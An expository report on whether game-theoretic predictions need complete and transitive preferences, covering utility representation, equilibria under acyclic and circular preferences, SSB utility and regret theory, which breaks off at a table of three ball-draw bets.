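# Complete and transitive preferences in game theory: what they do for prediction, and whether people have them

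## Preferences, choices and games: the terms needed

Game theory studies situations in which several people make decisions and the result for each of them depends on what the others do. Examples include firms competing on price, candidates competing for votes, bidders at an auction and jurors who must reach a verdict. Predicting what these people will do requires some description of what they want. Game theorists nearly always assume that each person can rank all the possible outcomes from best to worst, perhaps with ties. Such a ranking requires preferences to be complete, meaning that the person can compare any two outcomes, and transitive, meaning that someone who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C.

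Osborne (2002), in *An introduction to game theory*, dates the foundations of game theory to 1944, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They treated completeness and transitivity as axioms (assumptions a theory takes for granted) and added further axioms for choices that involve risk.

### Ranking outcomes

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, describe a person's preferences as the answers to an imaginary questionnaire. For every pair of options x and y, the person ticks one of three boxes to show that they like x better, like y better, or like both equally. Economists define strict preference and indifference from one relation, weak preference, which they write x ≽ y and read as "x is at least as good as y". It holds if the person likes x better or likes both equally.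 Strict preference (x ≻ y) means x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x. Indifference (x ∼ y) means each is at least as good as the other.

A traveller can holiday in Havana, Paris or Venice. She likes Havana best and the other two equally. She weakly prefers Havana to Paris but does not weakly prefer Paris to Havana, so she strictly prefers Havana to Paris, and likewise Havana to Venice. She weakly prefers Paris to Venice and Venice to Paris, so she is indifferent between them.

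Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person finds at least one of them at least as good as the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry gives the example of someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. This person's preferences are incomplete, and the two options are incomparable for them because they find neither at least as good as the other. Incomparability differs from indifference, because an indifferent person has compared the options and considers them equally good. Sensible rules can produce incomparability. Osborne and Rubinstein imagine a parent who counts one option as at least as good as another only if every one of his children does. If two children have opposite strict preferences over a pair of options, the parent cannot rank that pair.

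Transitivity is the assumption that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The traveller's preferences satisfy this too. Suppose, though, that her friend compares holidays on price, food and quiet, and prefers whichever wins on two of the three. The friend ranks them Havana, Paris, Venice on price; Paris, Venice, Havana on food; and Venice, Havana, Paris on quiet. Havana then beats Paris (on price and quiet), Paris beats Venice (on price and food), and Venice beats Havana (on food and quiet). The friend has a circular preference, or cycle, which is a chain of strict preferences that returns to its start.

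Transitivity can fail even when strict preferences contain no cycle. Imagine 1,000 cups of coffee, the first with no sugar, the next with one grain, and so on up to 999 grains. A drinker dislikes sugar but cannot taste a single grain, so he is indifferent between each cup and the next. If his preferences were transitive, he would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but he prefers the first. Whenever he strictly prefers one cup to another, the preferred cup has less sugar, so his strict preferences cannot form a cycle. This absence of cycles is called acyclicity, and it is a weaker condition than transitivity.

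### Lotteries and expected utility

Players in a game are often unsure what will happen, so they have to rank risky options as well as guaranteed outcomes. A lottery is an option that gives stated outcomes with stated probabilities, such as a half chance of going to Havana and a half chance of staying at home.

The main axiom about lotteries, independence, requires that a person who prefers lottery A to lottery B still prefers A when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. If the traveller prefers Havana to Paris, she should also prefer "heads Havana, tails home" to "heads Paris, tails home". The two gambles differ only if the coin lands heads, in which case the first gives her Havana and the second gives her Paris. Someone who judges every lottery by its worst possible outcome violates independence. If he prefers Havana to Paris but likes staying at home least,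 he is indifferent between the two gambles because they have the same worst outcome.

Expected utility is the rule that ranks lotteries by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their outcomes. In symbols, a lottery p that gives each outcome z with probability p(z) has the value

U(p) = Σ p(z) · u(z),

where u(z) is the number that stands for outcome z. Suppose u is 10 for Havana, 6 for Paris and 0 for home. The half chance of Havana is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the traveller takes a sure trip to Paris instead. Osborne and Rubinstein prove that, with finitely many prizes, a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries follows this rule exactly when it satisfies independence and a technical condition, continuity. (If a is better than b and b better than c, continuity means that some mixture of a and c is exactly as good as b.) So expected utility rests on more than completeness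 and transitivity, and the best-known evidence against it, the lottery choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised, bears on independence.

### Preferences, choices and utility numbers

A preference is a state of mind. People have preferences even about things they will never get to choose. In an example from the chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a man called Marty may prefer that no hurricane strikes Puerto Rico. A choice is the act of taking one of the available options. Economists usually connect the two by assuming that people know their options and pick the one they rank highest.

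People don't always choose what they prefer. The traveller may prefer Havana to Paris and still book Paris because she wrongly believes that Havana has sold out. Even when choices do follow preferences, an observer can misread them. Osborne and Rubinstein repeat an old story about a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant whose waiter offers salmon at $2.50 or steak at $4. He picks the salmon. The waiter then returns to say that the kitchen also has snails and frog's legs, which the diner detests, and he switches to steak. No ranking of the four dishes fits both choices. But a kitchen that serves frog's legs probably cooks a good steak, and if "good steak" and "poor steak" count as different outcomes, one ranking fits both choices: good steak, salmon, poor steak, and then the rest. Whether choices look inconsistent therefore depends on how the observer describes the options. But an observer who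 may redescribe options without limit can explain away any cycle, and then the claim that preferences are transitive has no content.

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choices, without reference to mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences reports that economists have largely not followed him, while its *Game Theory* entry reports that many theorists still do, partly because they want game theory to cover bees and firms as well as human minds. Samuelson's definition is awkward for studying whether people can rank their options, because a person who has to pick something will do so whether or not she can compare the options. If every pick counts as a preference, there is almost no room for incomparability. This report therefore uses "preference" to mean the mental ranking and treats choices as evidence about it.

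A utility number shows where an option ranks in a person's preferences. Imagine someone who writes her options on lined paper, with better ones on higher lines and equally good ones on the same line, and then numbers the lines so that higher lines get higher numbers. Those numbers are an ordinal utility. She can make this list because her preferences are complete and transitive. The numbers do not measure pleasure. A banana gets a higher number than an apple because she prefers it, so the higher number is not her reason for choosing it. The numbers also do not measure how strongly she feels. Osborne points out that the numbers 0, 1 and 100 for three options describe the same preferences as 0, 100 and 101.

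Expected utility depends on more than the order of the numbers. Squaring the traveller's 10, 6 and 0 gives 100, 36 and 0, which keeps Havana, Paris and home in the same order. But the half chance of Havana is now worth 50 against 36 for Paris, so she would gamble. The only changes sure to preserve her preferences between lotteries are multiplying all the numbers by the same positive amount and adding the same amount to each.

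### What "rational" means

In this literature, a rational person has consistent preferences and acts on them. Those preferences can be for anything. Osborne's example is someone who values each unit of her own income as much as two units of another person's. She is indifferent between "1 for me, 4 for the other" and "3 for me, 0 for the other", and prefers both to "2 for me, 1 for the other". She is somewhat altruistic and still rational. A vengeful person who will pay to see an enemy suffer is also rational, and Osborne and Rubinstein note that the same is true of someone who always picks whatever causes her the most pain.

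In *Rationality in Economics*, Hammond complains that rationality has become little more than a consistency criterion, and argues that true rationality must also restrict what it is reasonable to pursue. He has a point about the everyday meaning of the word. But for prediction, requiring only consistency is an advantage, because the same theory can then cover both generous and selfish people, provided someone can find out which they are.

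### Players, strategies and two ways to solve a game

The decision-makers in a game are its players. A strategy is a player's plan for what to do in every situation that might come up. The players' strategies together produce an outcome, and each player ranks the outcomes by preference. A belief is what a player expects, especially about what the other players will do.

In the game Bach or Stravinsky, two friends must each choose between two concerts without consulting each other. Both want company, but player 1 would rather hear Bach and player 2 Stravinsky. The first number in each cell is player 1's utility and the second is player 2's.

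| | Player 2: Bach | Player 2: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Bach** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Player 1's best choice depends on what he believes player 2 will do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player prefers to deviate alone. Both going to Bach is an equilibrium, because either player would end up alone by switching. Both going to Stravinsky is an equilibrium for the same reason, but the two outcomes in which they go to different concerts are not. So even when both players have complete and transitive preferences, the theory narrows the four possible outcomes only to two.

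Some games have no equilibrium of this simple kind. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, so whatever they show, the loser wants to switch. The game has an equilibrium only if the players can randomise. They then face lotteries, so game theory needs expected utility here.

When players move in turn, a tree shows the game better than a table. Suppose player 1 has $10 to divide. He can split it evenly, which ends the game, or propose to keep $9, which player 2 can accept or refuse.

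```
Player 1
 ├─ splits evenly ──────────────────────  $5 each
 └─ proposes to keep $9 ── Player 2
                            ├─ accepts ──  $9 and $1
                            └─ refuses ──  $0 each
```

Backward induction solves such a game from its last move. If player 2 cares only about her own money, she accepts, since $1 is better than nothing. Player 1 foresees this, compares $9 with $5, and proposes to keep $9. If player 2 is instead vengeful, and would rather both got nothing than accept $1 from someone who keeps $9, she refuses. Player 1, if he knows this, compares $0 with $5 and proposes an even split. The prediction changes because player 2 ranks these two outcomes differently, even though the rules and the sums of money are the same.

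Real people do not behave like the pair who care only about money. Osborne and Rubinstein gave a similar problem to about 19,000 students, asking them to imagine dividing $100 with another person who could refuse the offer. About half proposed an even split, and only about 11 percent offered the other person $0 or $1. The money was imaginary, but they report that a long history of experiments has produced similar results. They attribute the mismatch to the preferences that the textbook version assigns to the players, since many people like fairness and many take a low offer as an insult. They do not think the results necessarily count against backward induction.

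### Incomplete preferences and incomplete information

Player 1 could work backwards only because he knew how player 2 ranked the outcomes. Suppose that he does not know whether she is vengeful. This is incomplete information: a player lacks some fact about the game, often a fact about another player's preferences. Player 2's own ranking may be perfectly complete. Player 1 can deal with his ignorance by forming a belief and treating the greedy proposal as a lottery. If his utility is simply his money and he puts the chance that she is vengeful at one in four, the proposal is worth 0.75 × $9 = $6.75, which beats $5. Once that chance rises above four in nine, he does better to split evenly. (Imperfect information is something else again. It means that a player must move without knowing some other move, as the two concert-goers do.)

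Incomplete preferences cause a different problem. Suppose player 2 herself cannot rank a dollar with an insult against no dollar with revenge. Even if player 1 knew the rules, the sums of money and everything about her state of mind, he could only guess what she would do, because she has no ranking from which he could work it out.

We can work out by logic how much of a prediction is lost in such a case, or when a player's preferences run in a circle, and completeness and transitivity turn out to matter in different ways. Only experiments can settle whether people's preferences satisfy the two axioms.

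## What completeness and transitivity contribute to a prediction

An observer who wants to predict someone's choices usually knows only some of her preferences. If her preferences are complete, then for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If they are transitive, the observer can infer some of her preferences from others. If both axioms hold, he can also represent all her preferences by assigning each option a number, as game theorists usually do.

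### From preferences to numbers

A utility function u represents a person's preferences if x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). According to a theorem in MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Theory of Choice*, preferences over a finite set of options can be represented this way if and only if they are complete and transitive.

Preferences with a numerical representation satisfy both axioms. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so the preferences are complete. If one number is at least as large as a second, and the second is at least as large as a third, then the first is at least as large as the third, so the preferences are transitive.

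*Preference and Utility* (2018), another set of lecture notes, proves the converse by giving each option a score equal to the number of options it is at least as good as, counting itself. For the traveller who likes Havana best and is indifferent between Paris and Venice, Havana scores 3 and the other two score 2 each.

1. If x ≽ y, then u(x) ≥ u(y). Take any option z that counts towards y's score, so that y ≽ z. By transitivity x ≽ z, so z counts towards x's score too. Hence x scores at least as much as y.
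2. If x ≻ y, then u(x) > u(y). Everything that counts towards y's score also counts towards x's, by step 1. In addition, x counts towards its own score, because completeness makes every option at least as good as itself. But x does not count towards y's score, since y is not at least as good as x. So x scores at least one more.
3. If u(x) ≥ u(y), then x ≽ y. Suppose x were not at least as good as y. By completeness y would be at least as good as x, so y ≻ x, and by step 2 y would have the higher score, which contradicts the assumption.

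The recipe fails for people who violate an axiom. For the friend who prefers Havana to Paris, Paris to Venice and Venice to Havana, each city scores 2, as if she were indifferent between them. No other numbers could represent her preferences, because Havana's number would have to be higher than itself. For the parent whose two children disagree about a pair of options, each option scores 1. These equal scores wrongly imply indifference, and unequal scores would imply a preference that he does not have. The coffee drinker has no cycle of strict preferences, but no numbers could represent his preferences either. His indifference between neighbouring cups would require all 1,000 cups to have the same number, yet he prefers the first cup to the last.

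The theorem can need more than the two axioms when there are infinitely many options. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of a car buyer who ranks cars by fuel efficiency and looks at acceleration only to break ties. Her preferences are complete and transitive. Suppose both qualities vary continuously and some utility function represents her preferences. At each level of fuel efficiency, there is then a gap between the utility of the slowest car and that of the fastest. Gaps for different levels cannot overlap, because she prefers every car at a higher level to every car at a lower one. Each gap contains a fraction, so there are at least as many fractions as levels of fuel efficiency. But a continuous scale has more points than there are fractions, so no such utility function exists. Osborne and Rubinstein credit this result to Gérard Debreu, who published it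 in 1954. Economists exclude such cases by assuming continuity, which here means that a small enough change to the options cannot overturn a strict preference.

For prediction, the most useful consequence of the two axioms is that every finite menu contains a best option, meaning one that is at least as good as everything else on it. Osborne and Rubinstein prove this without using numbers. Suppose x is the best option so far, and someone adds y to the menu. By completeness, x ≽ y or y ≽ x. If x ≽ y, then x is still best. Otherwise y ≽ x, and since x is at least as good as the other options, transitivity implies that y is too, so y is now best. If several options tie for best, the observer can predict only that the person will pick one of them. An infinite menu may have no best option. For example, someone who wants as much money as possible and may name any sum can always do better by naming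 a larger one.

### Counting what the axioms exclude

An assumption helps an observer make predictions only if it rules out something that could otherwise happen. If someone has preferences among three outcomes, A, B and C, with no ties, each of the three pairs can go either way, which gives eight patterns. Six are rankings. Transitivity rules out the other two, which are cycles: A over B, B over C and C over A, and the reverse. An observer who knows that someone prefers A to B and B to C can therefore predict that she prefers A to C. If he knows instead that she prefers both A and C to B, transitivity doesn't help him predict her preference between A and C, because either one would complete a ranking.

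Transitivity excludes a far larger share of the possible patterns when there are more outcomes. Five outcomes make ten pairs and therefore 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, of which only 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 are rankings. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives the formula for the number of patterns, which mathematicians call "tournaments". With ten outcomes, about one pattern in 9.7 million is a ranking.

Completeness also excludes patterns. Without it, a person may find two outcomes incomparable, so each pair has three possible answers instead of two. The table shows how many patterns remain possible under each assumption, again assuming no ties.

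| Assumption | Three outcomes | Five outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither axiom | 27 | 59,049 |
| Completeness only | 8 | 1,024 |
| Transitivity only | 19 | 4,231 |
| Both axioms | 6 | 120 |

Someone who accepts both axioms can discover a ranking of five outcomes without asking about all ten pairs. Six questions would not always be enough, because six two-way answers can distinguish at most 2⁶ = 64 cases, and there are 120 rankings. Seven answers can distinguish 128. Audet (2025), in *Optimal sorting with comparisons involving three elements*, gives the general form of this lower bound and notes that a method called Ford–Johnson attains it for up to 11 items. OpenDSA's *Optimal Sorting*, a chapter of an online computer science textbook, explains how the method works for five:

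- Compare A with B and C with D, and then compare the two winners. Suppose A beats B, C beats D, and A beats C. By transitivity A also beats D, so A, C and D form a chain, and B belongs somewhere below A. Of the 120 rankings, 15 are still possible.
- Find E's place in the chain by comparing it with C, the middle outcome, and then with A or D. This brings the total to five comparisons.
- Find B's place. Since B is below A, only two or three outcomes remain that it could fall above or below, and two more comparisons are enough.

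If all seven questions are needed, an observer can infer the preferences over the other three pairs from transitivity. An observer who assumed only completeness would still have 2³ = 8 possible patterns for those three pairs. For ten outcomes, the same method needs at most 22 of the 45 comparisons.

OpenDSA presents the method as a way to run a sports tournament, but warns that it unrealistically assumes a rematch between the same two teams would have the same result. People's answers can change too. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* lists further assumptions that economists often leave unstated, including that preferences are stable, that they do not depend on context, and that people choose what they rank highest. Without these assumptions, even a complete and transitive ranking collected on Monday may not predict what the person does on Tuesday.

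### A game that rankings can solve

In some games, a prediction requires only the players' rankings of the outcomes. Bonanno's textbook *Game Theory* (2015) describes two colleagues, Doug and Ed, who are tied for a best-worker prize. Each can make a normal effort or an extra effort, which takes time away from his family. If only one makes the extra effort, he wins. Otherwise nobody does. Each would give up the family time to win the prize, and is envious enough to give it up just to stop the other from winning. Each cell in the table shows the outcome's place in Doug's ranking and then in Ed's.

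| | Ed: normal effort | Ed: extra effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Doug: normal effort** | Nobody wins (2nd, 2nd) | Ed wins (4th, 1st) |
| **Doug: extra effort** | Doug wins (1st, 4th) | Nobody wins, both lose family time (3rd, 3rd) |

If Ed makes a normal effort, Doug gets his first choice by making an extra effort and his second by making a normal one. If Ed makes an extra effort, Doug gets his third choice by matching it and his fourth by not doing so. Extra effort is better for Doug in both cases, so he does not need to guess what Ed will do. The same reasoning applies to Ed. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, both make the extra effort and neither wins, although both would have preferred that both make a normal effort.

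Doug's utilities for the four outcomes could be 3, 2, 1 and 0, or 1,000, 2, 1 and −50, and the prediction would be the same. Rankings are also enough to find any Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises, as long as the rules of the game involve no chance. To check for one, a theorist only has to compare each player's outcome with those he could get by deviating alone.

### Where rankings are not enough

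When chance is involved, a ranking of outcomes may not be enough to predict a choice. In another of Bonanno's examples, two people bid for a painting, and each may bid $100 or $200. The higher bidder wins and pays her bid, and a coin toss settles a tie. One bidder would most like to win at $100, next to win at $200, and least of all to lose. She is sure that her rival will bid $100. Bidding $200 therefore guarantees her middle outcome, while bidding $100 gives her an even chance of her best or her worst. We cannot tell from her ranking of the three outcomes which bid she prefers, just as we could not tell from the traveller's ranking of Havana, Paris and home whether she would gamble on Havana.

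The same problem arises when the players themselves create the uncertainty by randomising. For example, a photographer (Row) wants a picture of a celebrity (Column) as she leaves a hotel. He can wait at the front door (A) or the back door (B), and she can leave by the front (L) or the back (R). He values a picture at the front at 1, a picture at the back at x > 1, and getting no picture at 0. She only wants to avoid him.

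| | Celebrity: front (L) | Celebrity: back (R) |
|---|---|---|
| **Photographer: front (A)** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Photographer: back (B)** | 0, 1 | x, 0 |

As in matching pennies, there is no equilibrium without randomising. In an equilibrium with randomising, she must leave him indifferent between the doors. If he strictly preferred one door he would always wait there, she would always use the other, and he would then want to move. Let q be the probability that she leaves by the front. Waiting at the front is worth q to him, and waiting at the back is worth x(1 − q). These are equal when

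q = x / (1 + x).

She leaves by the front with probability 2/3 if x is 2 and 4/5 if x is 4. The photographer ranks the three outcomes in the same order in both cases, so his ranking isn't enough to calculate her probability.

Whatever x is, he waits at each door half the time, because that makes her indifferent between them. So the more he values the back-door picture relative to the other, the less often he gets it. The probability is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 when x is 2, and 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10 when x is 4.

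To find x, an observer has to ask the photographer about lotteries. The observer could offer him a choice between a certain front-door picture and some chance of a back-door picture, and look for the chance that makes him indifferent. That chance is one half if x is 2 and one quarter if x is 4. The observer doesn't need to ask the celebrity about lotteries, because only two outcomes matter to her and she wants the better one to be as likely as possible. Using a single number such as x for every lottery assumes expected utility, and so assumes independence as well as completeness and transitivity. Assuming expected utility, the mathematician John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players can randomise.

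### What the axioms leave open

People can have complete and transitive preferences and still want different things. In the division of $10, for example, a player 2 who cares only about money accepts the greedy proposal, and a vengeful one refuses it. To predict the response, an observer has to find out which kind of player 2 he is dealing with.

The axioms also don't determine what players believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants to cross a river by one of three bridges. The first is safe, the second carries a 10 percent risk of death from falling rocks, and the third a 20 percent risk from cobras. On his own, he takes the safe bridge. But if he is a fugitive and an armed pursuer is waiting at one of the bridges, his best choice depends on where he expects her to be. He still ranks survival above death, but an observer can no longer predict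 which bridge he will take from that ranking alone.

A game may have several equilibria even if we know the players' preferences exactly. The two friends choosing between Bach and Stravinsky have one equilibrium in which both go to Bach and another in which both go to Stravinsky. If they can randomise, there is a third, in which each goes to his or her own favourite concert with probability 2/3 and they end up at different concerts with probability 5/9.

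### Two meanings of "prerequisite"

Bonanno assumes completeness and transitivity throughout his textbook, and it is common to treat them as prerequisites for game theory. They are prerequisites in the sense that, by the representation theorem, a theorist can represent a player's preferences by utility numbers only if those preferences satisfy both axioms.

Game theory can make some predictions without the axioms. It also doesn't need utility numbers. Hammond points out that once a person has a preference ordering, it does not matter whether any utility function represents it. No utility function represents the car buyer's preferences over every car she could imagine, but she can still find the best one in any showroom.

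An observer can also make a prediction when a player's preferences don't form an ordering. To predict that Doug will make an extra effort, the observer needs only two of the six comparisons between his four outcomes. Doug prefers winning to nobody winning when Ed makes a normal effort, and he prefers nobody winning to Ed winning when Ed makes an extra effort. If Doug cannot rank the two outcomes in which nobody wins, his preferences are incomplete, but he still makes the extra effort. Now suppose he keeps his original preferences except that he would rather see Ed win than win himself. His preferences then form a cycle, which violates transitivity, but his choice is the same because he never has to choose between his own victory and Ed's.

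## Circular preferences and what can still be predicted

The friend who compares holidays on price, food and quiet prefers Havana to Paris, Paris to Venice, and Venice to Havana. An observer who knows these preferences can predict her choice between any two of the cities, but not her choice from all three, because whichever city she picks, there is another that she prefers. She will probably still go to one of them, but her preferences don't determine which.

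The agent could instead offer her two cities and then offer the third in exchange for the one she chose. Suppose he starts with Havana and Paris. If she treats each choice separately, she picks Havana and then swaps it for Venice. If she looks ahead, she sees that she would swap Havana for Venice but would keep Paris. She prefers Paris to Venice, so she picks Paris. The table shows where she ends up for each order.

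| Offered first | Offered second | If she treats each choice separately | If she looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Havana or Paris | Venice | Venice | Paris |
| Paris or Venice | Havana | Havana | Venice |
| Venice or Havana | Paris | Paris | Havana |

Someone who ranked the cities would end up with her favourite in all six cases. For the friend, the observer also needs to know the order of the offers and whether she looks ahead, but once he knows both he can predict the result exactly. (An agent who kept bringing back rejected cities and charged a fee for each swap would be running a money pump, the subject of a later section.)

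A cycle affects only some menus. Suppose the friend also considers Lisbon and Rome, and prefers Rome to Lisbon and both to the other three cities. Five cities make 31 possible menus, and she has a best option on all of them except the menu of Havana, Paris and Venice. If she instead likes Lisbon and Rome less than the other three, four of the 31 menus have no best option, but the observer can still expect her not to pick Lisbon or Rome from those four.

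An option is unbeaten if the person strictly prefers nothing else on the menu to it. Brandl and Brandt (2017) point out in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* that, when the number of options is finite, every menu has an unbeaten option if and only if preferences are acyclic. If preferences contain a cycle, the menu of options in that cycle has no unbeaten option. Conversely, if a finite menu has no unbeaten option, the person can start at any option on it, move to one she prefers, then to one she prefers to that, and so on. Because the menu is finite, she must eventually return to an option she has already left, which completes a cycle.

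### Equilibrium in games where players take turns

Acyclicity is also the condition that guarantees an equilibrium in sequential games, in which players move in turn. The mathematician Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that every finite sequential game has a Nash equilibrium if the players' payoffs are numbers. Le Roux (2007), in *Acyclicity of Preferences, Nash Equilibria, and Subgame Perfect Equilibria*, replaced the numbers with outcomes of any kind and let each player have any preferences over them. He proved that the following statements are equivalent:

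- Every player's strict preferences are acyclic.
- Every finite sequential game with these players and outcomes has a Nash equilibrium.
- Every such game has a subgame perfect equilibrium, which is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in the whole game and in each part of it that starts at a later move.

Le Roux checked the whole proof with Coq, a computer program that verifies each logical step.

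He uses a game with one player and one move to show that a cycle can prevent equilibrium. The player chooses among the outcomes in her cycle, which for the friend are Havana, Paris and Venice. A Nash equilibrium would be a choice she does not want to change, but whichever city she chooses, she prefers one of the others.

The other half of the proof shows how to find an equilibrium if nobody's preferences contain a cycle.

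1. Turn each player's preferences into a full ranking without reversing any of them. Acyclic preferences always leave at least one outcome unbeaten, so put an unbeaten outcome at the top of the list. Remove it, put an outcome that is unbeaten among the rest in second place, and continue until none are left.
2. Solve the game backwards from its last moves, using these rankings. By Kuhn's argument, the result is a subgame perfect equilibrium for players who have the rankings.
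3. Return to the original preferences. A player deviates only if he prefers the outcome he would get by deviating. The rankings contain every strict preference the players started with, plus some extra ones. If nobody wants to deviate when we include the extra preferences, nobody wants to when we take them away.

Step 1 matters because solving the game backwards with the original preferences can fail when those preferences are incomplete, meaning that players leave some outcomes unranked.

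The theorem is about what holds in every game. A player with circular preferences may still play many games that have an equilibrium. Doug played such a game when he preferred Ed's victory to his own but never had to choose between the two.

### Indifference that is not transitive

Both results require only acyclicity, so they also cover the coffee drinker, an example the psychologist R. Duncan Luce made famous in 1956. Basu and Pattanaik trace the underlying puzzle to the ancient Greek paradox of the heap in *Nash equilibria of games when players' preferences are quasi-transitive* (2018), and they consider it untenable to assume that indifference is transitive.

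Suppose the drinker can taste a difference of 50 grains or more, and consider cups with 0, 30 and 60 grains. He prefers 0 to 60 and is indifferent between the other pairs. Three strict rankings, from best to worst, are consistent with that preference: (0, 30, 60), (0, 60, 30) and (30, 0, 60). The top cup is always 0 or 30, so an observer can predict that he will not choose 60. If he chooses from all 1,000 cups, he will take one of the 50 cups with fewer than 50 grains. A ranking would give a more precise prediction, but this one still excludes 95 percent of the cups.

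Basu and Pattanaik study games between players like the coffee drinker. They assume quasi-transitivity, meaning that strict preference is transitive even if indifference is not. Every transitive preference is quasi-transitive, and every quasi-transitive preference is acyclic. The coffee drinker's preferences are quasi-transitive because if one cup has at least 50 fewer grains than a second, and the second has at least 50 fewer than a third, he can taste the difference between the first and the third. Basu and Pattanaik give a set of axioms that guarantee a Nash equilibrium in games between such players.

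The order of offers can still affect what these players choose. If someone offers the drinker each cup in exchange for the one before it, he may accept every time, since he is indifferent, and end up with 999 grains. Basu and Pattanaik observe that such a person would regard the whole series as a mistake. He might also take 30 grains over 0 and 60 over 30 on a whim, and then take 0 over 60 because he prefers it. An observer who saw only these three choices could wrongly conclude that his preferences are circular.

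### Why players who move at once need more than preferences between outcomes

When players move at the same time, acyclic preferences don't guarantee an equilibrium without randomising, as matching pennies shows. Randomising solves the problem only if the players have preferences between lotteries.

*Discrete Non Determinism and Nash Equilibria for Strategy-Based Games* (Le Roux, 2007) examines what happens if we know only the players' preferences between outcomes. Its game has the same structure as matching pennies, but the four cells contain four different outcomes, and each player's only preferences are the two that make him or her want to switch strategies. If the column player moves some probability from her left strategy to her right, she gains when the row player plays one of his strategies and loses when he plays the other. Her preferences don't indicate which of these matters more,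 so she doesn't prefer the change. The same is true of the row player, so every pair of strategies in which both players randomise is an equilibrium, whatever the probabilities. For the photographer and the celebrity, by contrast, utilities gave an exact probability for each door.

So an observer needs to know how strongly players prefer one outcome to another. If a player's preferences fit expected utility theory, the observer can get this from differences between her utility numbers. A player with circular preferences has no utility numbers, but her preferences can still have strengths.

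### A number for each pair of options

With a utility function u, a person prefers x to y when the difference u(x) − u(y) is positive. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) describes a more general approach by the economist Wayne Shafer, who in 1974 replaced this difference with a function v(x, y). The person finds x at least as good as y if v(x, y) ≥ 0. The function must satisfy v(x, y) = −v(y, x), so swapping x and y changes only the sign of v. Many theorists interpret v as the strength of the preference.

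If v is a difference between utilities, then v(x, z) = v(x, y) + v(y, z). Two positive numbers have a positive sum, so preferences cannot form a cycle. Without that equation, they can. For example, someone might have

v(A, B) = 1, v(B, C) = 2, v(C, A) = 3.

She prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and feels most strongly about the last of these.

In 1982 the decision theorist Peter Fishburn extended this approach to lotteries. In his theory, skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility, the strength of preference for lottery p over lottery q is

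v(p, q) = Σ p(x) · q(y) · v(x, y),

where the sum runs over every pair of outcomes. In other words, we imagine drawing one outcome from each lottery separately, and average the strength of preference between the two. If v is a difference between utilities, the formula reduces to the difference between the lotteries' expected utilities. Otherwise the person may violate transitivity, independence or both.

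An observer can measure these strengths by asking about lotteries, as he could for the photographer. The person above is indifferent between A and a lottery that gives C with probability 1/4 and B with probability 3/4, because 1/4 × 3 − 3/4 × 1 = 0. When she reports this indifference, he can infer that her preference for C over A is three times as strong as her preference for A over B.

He can then predict which lottery she would choose if she could have any mixture of A, B and C. Let the mixture give them with probabilities a, b and c. Its strength against each sure outcome is:

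- against A: −b + 3c
- against B: a − 2c
- against C: −3a + 2b

All three are zero if a = 1/3, b = 1/2 and c = 1/6. She is therefore indifferent between this mixture and each sure outcome. This makes her indifferent between the mixture and any other lottery over the three outcomes, so there is no lottery she prefers to it.

It is also the only unbeaten lottery. For any other mixture, at least one of the three numbers is negative, so she prefers some sure outcome to it. For example, an equal chance of each outcome scores 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 against B, so she would rather have B.

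The weight on each outcome is proportional to the strength of her preference between the other two. B gets the largest weight because her strongest preference is between A and C. If v(C, A) were 1 instead of 3, her preferences would still cycle in the same direction, but the weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. So an observer who knew only the direction of the cycle could not work out the weights.

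Brandl and Brandt use von Neumann's 1928 theorem to explain why an unbeaten lottery exists however many outcomes there are. We can treat the numbers v(x, y) as payoffs in a game like rock, paper, scissors, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The theorem guarantees a way of randomising that does not lose on average to any opponent, and the same probabilities make an unbeaten lottery.

The mixture can be a division of money instead of a lottery. Brandl and Brandt imagine 100 delegates who vote on how to divide a national budget among education, transport, health and the military. Each delegate ranks the proposals, but 70 prefer A to B, 55 prefer B to C, and 55 prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. (A fourth proposal, D, loses heavily to both A and C.) If we use the majorities' margins of 40, 10 and 10 as strengths, the unbeaten budget is one sixth A, one sixth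 B and two thirds C, which gives 25 percent to education, 26.7 to transport, 30 to health and 18.3 to the military. The calculation assumes that the delegates' preferences are linear in a suitable sense, which excludes diminishing returns to spending on a department.

When the options cannot be divided, the prediction holds only if the person sticks to the lottery's result or the rules stop her from changing it. She is content with the lottery until the draw, but if it gives her A and she is still free to change, she will want C.

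### Regret theory and the direction of cycles

In 1982, the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published regret theory, a possible explanation for circular preferences. In this theory, someone choosing between two actions compares what each would give her in the same circumstances. She expects to feel regret if the action she rejected would have turned out better, and to rejoice if it would have turned out worse. How strongly she prefers one action to the other is the average of these comparisons, weighted by the probability of each circumstance, with large differences counting more than proportionally.

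Suppose someone will draw a red, white or blue ball, each with probability 1/3, and there are three bets:

| | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bet X** | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| **Bet Y** | $20 | $30 | $10 |
| **Bet Z** | $30 | $10 | $20 |

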